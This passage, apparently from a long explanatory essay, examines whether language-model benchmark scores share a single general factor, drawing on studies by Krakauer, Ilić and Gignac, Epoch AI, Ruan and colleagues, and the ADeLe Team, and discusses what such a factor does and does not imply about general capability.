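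The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four, and groups this small can establish little. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, to destroy any relation between the benchmarks, the first component still captured more than 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen more often. Krakauer accepts that the last group, of four models, is too small to test and relies more on a fall from 92% to 77% between two earlier groups of seven, measured on five benchmarks. This corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.71. For any one pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size between two groups of seven is less than one standard error.

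Even a real fall in the correlations would not necessarily mean that models had specialised. In the example of the common trend, reducing the trend's variance from 3 to 1 lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5, although the skills themselves have not changed. The 2023–24 group included models as far apart as Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4. Later models score near the top of several older benchmarks, so there is less variation for the benchmarks to share. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found across 156 models is better evidence about recent systems than results from a group of four.

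Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs beneath the factor. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But subtraction produces nearly the same average whether or not there is any trade-off. When five standardised tests correlate about equally, the first component is in effect a model's average score. Removing it leaves five deviations from that average, and for every model these add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance. If each deviation has variance v and each pair has covariance c (the unscaled form of a correlation), then

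5v + 20c = 0

because each of the ten pairs counts twice. The correlation, c/v, is therefore −1/4, almost exactly Krakauer's average. For four tests the figure is −1/3, so it is also unsurprising that four of the six pairs in the smaller battery were negative in both of the periods Krakauer compared.

Individual pairs that depart far from −1/4 are more informative. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. These correlations suggest one group factor for hard reasoning and another for routine execution, though the sample is only 19 models. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47 when Krakauer removed only the time trend, so the −0.80 does not mean that models that are good at school arithmetic tend to be bad at graduate science.

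### Shared training

Krakauer lists overlapping training text as another possible source of the positive manifold. However, text that every model has seen cannot produce a correlation by itself, because correlations depend on differences between models. Training produces correlations when some models get more or better text and improve on many benchmarks as a result. Shared text could also affect which skills improve together, for instance if models learn both mathematics and programming from the same web pages.

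None of these studies measured such differences directly. The nearest evidence is from Hardy and colleagues, who found that the contributor accounted for 8.6% of the variation in benchmark scores and architecture for 4.2%. They attribute the contributor's share partly to unrecorded choices of data, computing power and tuning. After they controlled for size and type of tuning, the contributor accounted for about 3% of the variance in the underlying abilities. This is a weak test of the effect of training text, because many contributors started from the same base models, so their models shared the same original training.

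Shared ancestry among models also remains a problem. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies. Hardy and colleagues instead modelled the similarity among each contributor's entries, but their method does not account for models from different contributors that share an ancestor.

### Whether to control for size

A serious objection to all these controls is that they may remove part of the ability researchers want to measure. Controlling for size does so if larger networks are more capable because they are larger. Suppose that a general ability has a variance of 3, of which size causes 2, and that every benchmark adds a specific part with a variance of 1. Two benchmarks then correlate at 3/4, which is also the share of the variance in each that the ability accounts for. After controlling for size, the ability's variance falls to 1 while the specific variance stays at 1, so the correlation falls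 to 1/2.

Suppose instead that size improves many separate skills directly, contributing a variance of 2 to each score, while a general ability unrelated to size contributes 1 and the specific part another 1. The correlations are again 3/4 before controlling for size and 1/2 after, but the general ability accounts for only a quarter of the variance. The scores and parameter counts are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which one is true.

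Which variables to control for therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing between two models of equal size needs the correlations that remain after controlling for size, but the uncontrolled correlations are more useful for predicting how a much larger model will do across many benchmarks. Similarly, a teacher comparing ten-year-olds should adjust for age, but a researcher studying how children's abilities develop should not, since age is part of what drives that development.

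In Kearns's preferred model, size feeds into capabilities, which determine the scores, though Kearns makes no causal claim for the model. If that model is right, a factor that closely follows size could still be a real capability. Calling the factor illusory would require a reason to think that size improves each skill separately, and a correlation between the factor and parameter count is not such a reason. The 0.48 that remains after Kearns's control is conservative with respect to parameter count, but differences in training could still account for some of it.

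## What a general factor does and does not say about general capability

If every model scored 30 points higher on every benchmark, a factor analysis would give the same result. A correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average, and the average would rise by the same 30 points. A general factor therefore describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is.

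### Level and range of ability

Weak models can have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that explained 65.6% of the variance among 591 models, but those models averaged 49% across the twelve tests and 18% on GSM8K's school arithmetic. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. Conversely, if models improved until they all got nearly full marks on every test, the remaining differences would be mostly chance and the factor would nearly disappear.

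In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) use the positive manifold to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the variance that AI systems' scores share across diverse tasks, including both verbal and spatial ones. They reject the more common definition, human-level ability, because human g appears at every level of ability, so they think general intelligence cannot itself be a level. They also reject definitions that list capabilities such as learning and acting autonomously, because they argue that these describe intelligence rather than general intelligence.

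Defining AGI by a general factor fits psychological usage, but it makes AGI a property of a population. A group of weak chatbots could meet the definition, while a single system that matched human experts at everything could not, because there would be no other systems' scores to correlate with its own. The definition therefore doesn't address what most people mean when they ask whether AGI is close, which is how capable a system is and across how wide a range of tasks.

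Researchers can measure breadth directly. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected score over a whole distribution of tasks. This requires only one model and no hidden variable, though somebody still has to choose the tasks. Two models can have the same average when one fails on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones, so the paper adds a second measure, the reciprocal of how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty. But this score falls as a model learns to solve harder tasks. If a model solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond, its spread is √(H³/12), so its generality by this measure is 3.5 when H is 1 and only 0.11 when H is 10. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar ability.

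The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to compare models that took different benchmarks, shows how a relative scale can be tied back to actual performance. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI fits them all together so that a model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An ECI of 150 can be interpreted only through the fitted curves, which convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers who optimise for particular benchmarks can inflate the index.

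### Achievement or intelligence

Even high scores across many tests may reflect what a model has learned rather than how well it handles something new. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and achievement as what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. In people, practice can raise a score without raising the ability behind it. People who took a 36-question version of Raven's matrices three times got about two more questions right each time, and later studies attributed such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategies. After about 600 hours of practice, one student could recall a string of 106 digits, when most adults manage about seven. But in another study, training people's memory for digits did not improve their memory for letters.

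Language models train on so much text that it may include the test questions or very similar ones. Gignac and Szodorai therefore suggest that "artificial general achievement" may be a better name for the factor. Correlations between test scores cannot show whether models reason or recall, because models with more or better training will score higher on many tests either way.

Ilić and Gignac also leave the question open. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts would write a new set of intelligence tests for a computer to take, and at the harder of two levels it would have to organise information for itself, without data supplied for the purpose. Ilić and Gignac thought that the models of 2024 had arguably met this standard to some extent, since developers know not to train on benchmarks.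 But they also thought that the models still generalised unreliably.

The distinction matters most for unfamiliar work. A model that has only learned to draft contracts is still useful for that, but its score on a contract benchmark is a poor predictor of how it would handle a kind of legal problem that nobody has written about.

### One ability or many

Concluding that a single ability produces the scores requires a further step. Epoch AI's component analysis from late 2025 covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have strengthened the pattern a little, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest.

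The first component accounted for about half the variance and had fairly even weights. Among the benchmarks that made up most of it, the weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. A parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance. Its largest positive weights were for tests of models as agents, such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35). Tests of video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26) had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

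A high score on the second component means that a model was better at agentic work, relative to mathematics and vision, than others at the same general level. Some of this component's weights must be negative, because it has to be orthogonal to the first component, whose weights are all positive. The negative weight on mathematics therefore does not mean that Claude models were bad at it.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and that ability is the only thing a developer can improve. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

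A single general capability and a set of unrelated skills that improve together would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. For example, if developers had budgets of different sizes and each divided its budget equally among ten unrelated skills, models with larger budgets would tend to score higher on all ten. The differences in budget would produce a strong general factor, just as differences in release date can. Thomson's sampling theory describes a middle case, in which an improvement helps every task that draws on it but no others.

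The history of AI includes examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The chat-template result from Hardy and colleagues is similar, since it linked a tuning choice to large differences in narrow skills but only a small difference in the general factor. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, as one would expect if the contingent view were right, but they might do the same if such training transferred well.

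Better evidence would come from changing something and seeing what else changes. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on, then checking whether it correlates with the first component. If the deep view is right, the correlation should appear immediately, whereas on the contingent view there would be little correlation until developers began working on that kind of task. Outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would bias the choice of test. Giving the same private test to several generations of models would help, because a correlation that appeared only after developers began working on the task would favour the contingent view.

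Another approach is to train copies of one model in different domains and test every copy on all of them. Gignac and Szodorai point out that AI allows experiments on the source of a general factor that would be impossible with people. If training in programming raised a general ability, scores on other benchmarks should rise in proportion to each benchmark's loading on the general factor. De la Fuente and colleagues applied the same reasoning to genetic variants. Such broad gains would be strong evidence for the deep view. A lack of transfer would be weaker evidence against it, because practice can improve the part of a score that is specific to one test and leave any general ability unchanged. The digit training had this effect in people, for whom a general factor is well established.

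The answer affects what to expect from further progress. In a deep world, models would also improve at tasks that nobody had trained them for. In a contingent world, Epoch AI argues, developers would have to spend money, data and computing power on each gain on each benchmark, though they could keep improving models across the board for as long as those resources lasted.

### Predicting new tasks

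Correlations can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what causes them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early example. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it, but model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised each model's benchmark scores in three principal components and predicted its accuracy on a new task from a weighted sum of the three, passed through an S-shaped curve.

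Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had called these tasks "emergent" because performance seemed to jump unpredictably at a certain scale. The components predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most models in the original sample.

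These results support a small number of dimensions more than a single one, because three components predicted best. Programming scores carried a lot of weight in predicting how well models would work as agents, so a model's general level was not all that mattered. The agent results are weaker evidence than the others, because the only stronger models held back for testing were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

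*One Capability or Many?*, from August 2026, tests more directly whether one number is enough. It used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026 for 421 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The scores cover twelve benchmarks, four of which represent paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a computer terminal), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using software tools while dealing with a customer). Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results come from these.

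The study's hypotheses and thresholds were set before the analysis. The first hypothesis, that one factor would dominate, passed easily. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance and was the only one that parallel analysis kept. The second hypothesis was that adjusting for release date would lower the first factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points. It narrowly failed, with a drop of 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 and so includes no drop.

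The third hypothesis, that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor, failed. They did group together when the study extracted three factors, a number parallel analysis did not support, but the factor they shared was not specifically economic. AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, loaded on it at 0.69, more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks.

To test its fourth hypothesis, which concerned prediction, the study hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factor scores. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. This gain is modest, but it is about a sixth of the variance that the average left unexplained, and its 95% interval excluded zero. With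 two methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors, though both methods were less accurate than ridge regression.

The structural test showed no separate economic factor, while the predictive test showed that a single number leaves out useful information. These results are compatible because a component too small to pass the structural test can still improve predictions. With 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, a second component needed about 13% of the total variance to pass parallel analysis, and it had less than 8%. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the missing information was not specific to economic tasks. The study did not test whether academic benchmarks alone can predict economic ones, because three economic benchmarks remained available whenever the fourth was hidden.

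In the study, a score for the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, while the average score explained 77%. When tests correlate this highly, a general-factor score should be almost the same as the average. The low figure is therefore probably due to how the study calculated factor scores rather than to the general factor being a bad predictor.

The findings above concern predicting one benchmark from others. Human g matters largely because it also predicts outcomes outside testing, such as educational attainment and income, and Gignac and Szodorai call for similar evidence about AI. Dhar and colleagues compared several models on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that the models better at the puzzles were not always the more popular ones. They compared only a few models on one kind of puzzle,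 so their result does not show that an average across many benchmarks would predict popularity equally badly.

### Abilities outside the battery

A factor can only summarise the tests that go into it, and similar tests make it look stronger. Suppose a general ability accounts for 40% of the variance in every test, a group factor such as verbal skill accounts for another 30%, and the rest is specific to each test. Ten verbal tests would correlate with one another at 0.7, and a one-factor model would estimate the general factor's share of the variance at 70%. Ten tests from ten different groups would correlate at 0.4, and the same model would give the correct 40%.

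Most batteries for language models are closer to the first case. Even *One Capability or Many?* dropped its only benchmark with images, because keeping it would have left at most 66 complete cases instead of 96. Epoch AI's analysis included vision and video, and its first component was much smaller, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative to factor analysis, makes the more basic objection that an ability cannot appear as a factor if every model in the sample has it or every model lacks it, because it then produces no differences between models. The population also changes with each generation of models, so the factors may change even if the tests stay the same. The team argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three underlying capabilities while also calling the models "jagged", meaning excellent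 at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead define the abilities in advance, using 18 scales for how much a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then plotted how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level of demand, which gave every model a profile that does not depend on the other models in the sample.

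The profiles contain information that a single number would hide. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. The scales also helped predict which questions a model would get right. On unfamiliar tasks, the predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

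But that accuracy is not evidence against a general factor. Even if models differed in only one ability, they would fail hard questions more often than easy ones, and good difficulty ratings would predict this. Zhou and colleagues also report that the demands correlate only moderately across questions. This shows that the scales describe different features of questions, but not whether the models' abilities vary separately. Testing that would require correlating the 18 ability scores across many more than 15 models.

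Jaggedness is also consistent with a dominant factor. If all models are good at calculus and bad at counting objects in a picture, this unevenness appears only in the average score for each task, which factor analysis ignores. The ADeLe Team's point about shared abilities implies this too. However, the team is right that the number of factors is not a count of what models can do.

A model's performance can also be very uneven across tests when one factor dominates. Suppose the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each of twelve tests. Among models with the same general ability, the standard deviation of scores on any one test would still be half that of the whole population. If these deviations are independent across tests and follow a bell curve, a typical model's best and worst results would be about 1.6 population standard deviations apart. In *One Capability or Many?*, predictions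 for GDPval explained 88% of the variance, yet the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction. Someone choosing a model for professional work from the other benchmarks alone would have underestimated it.
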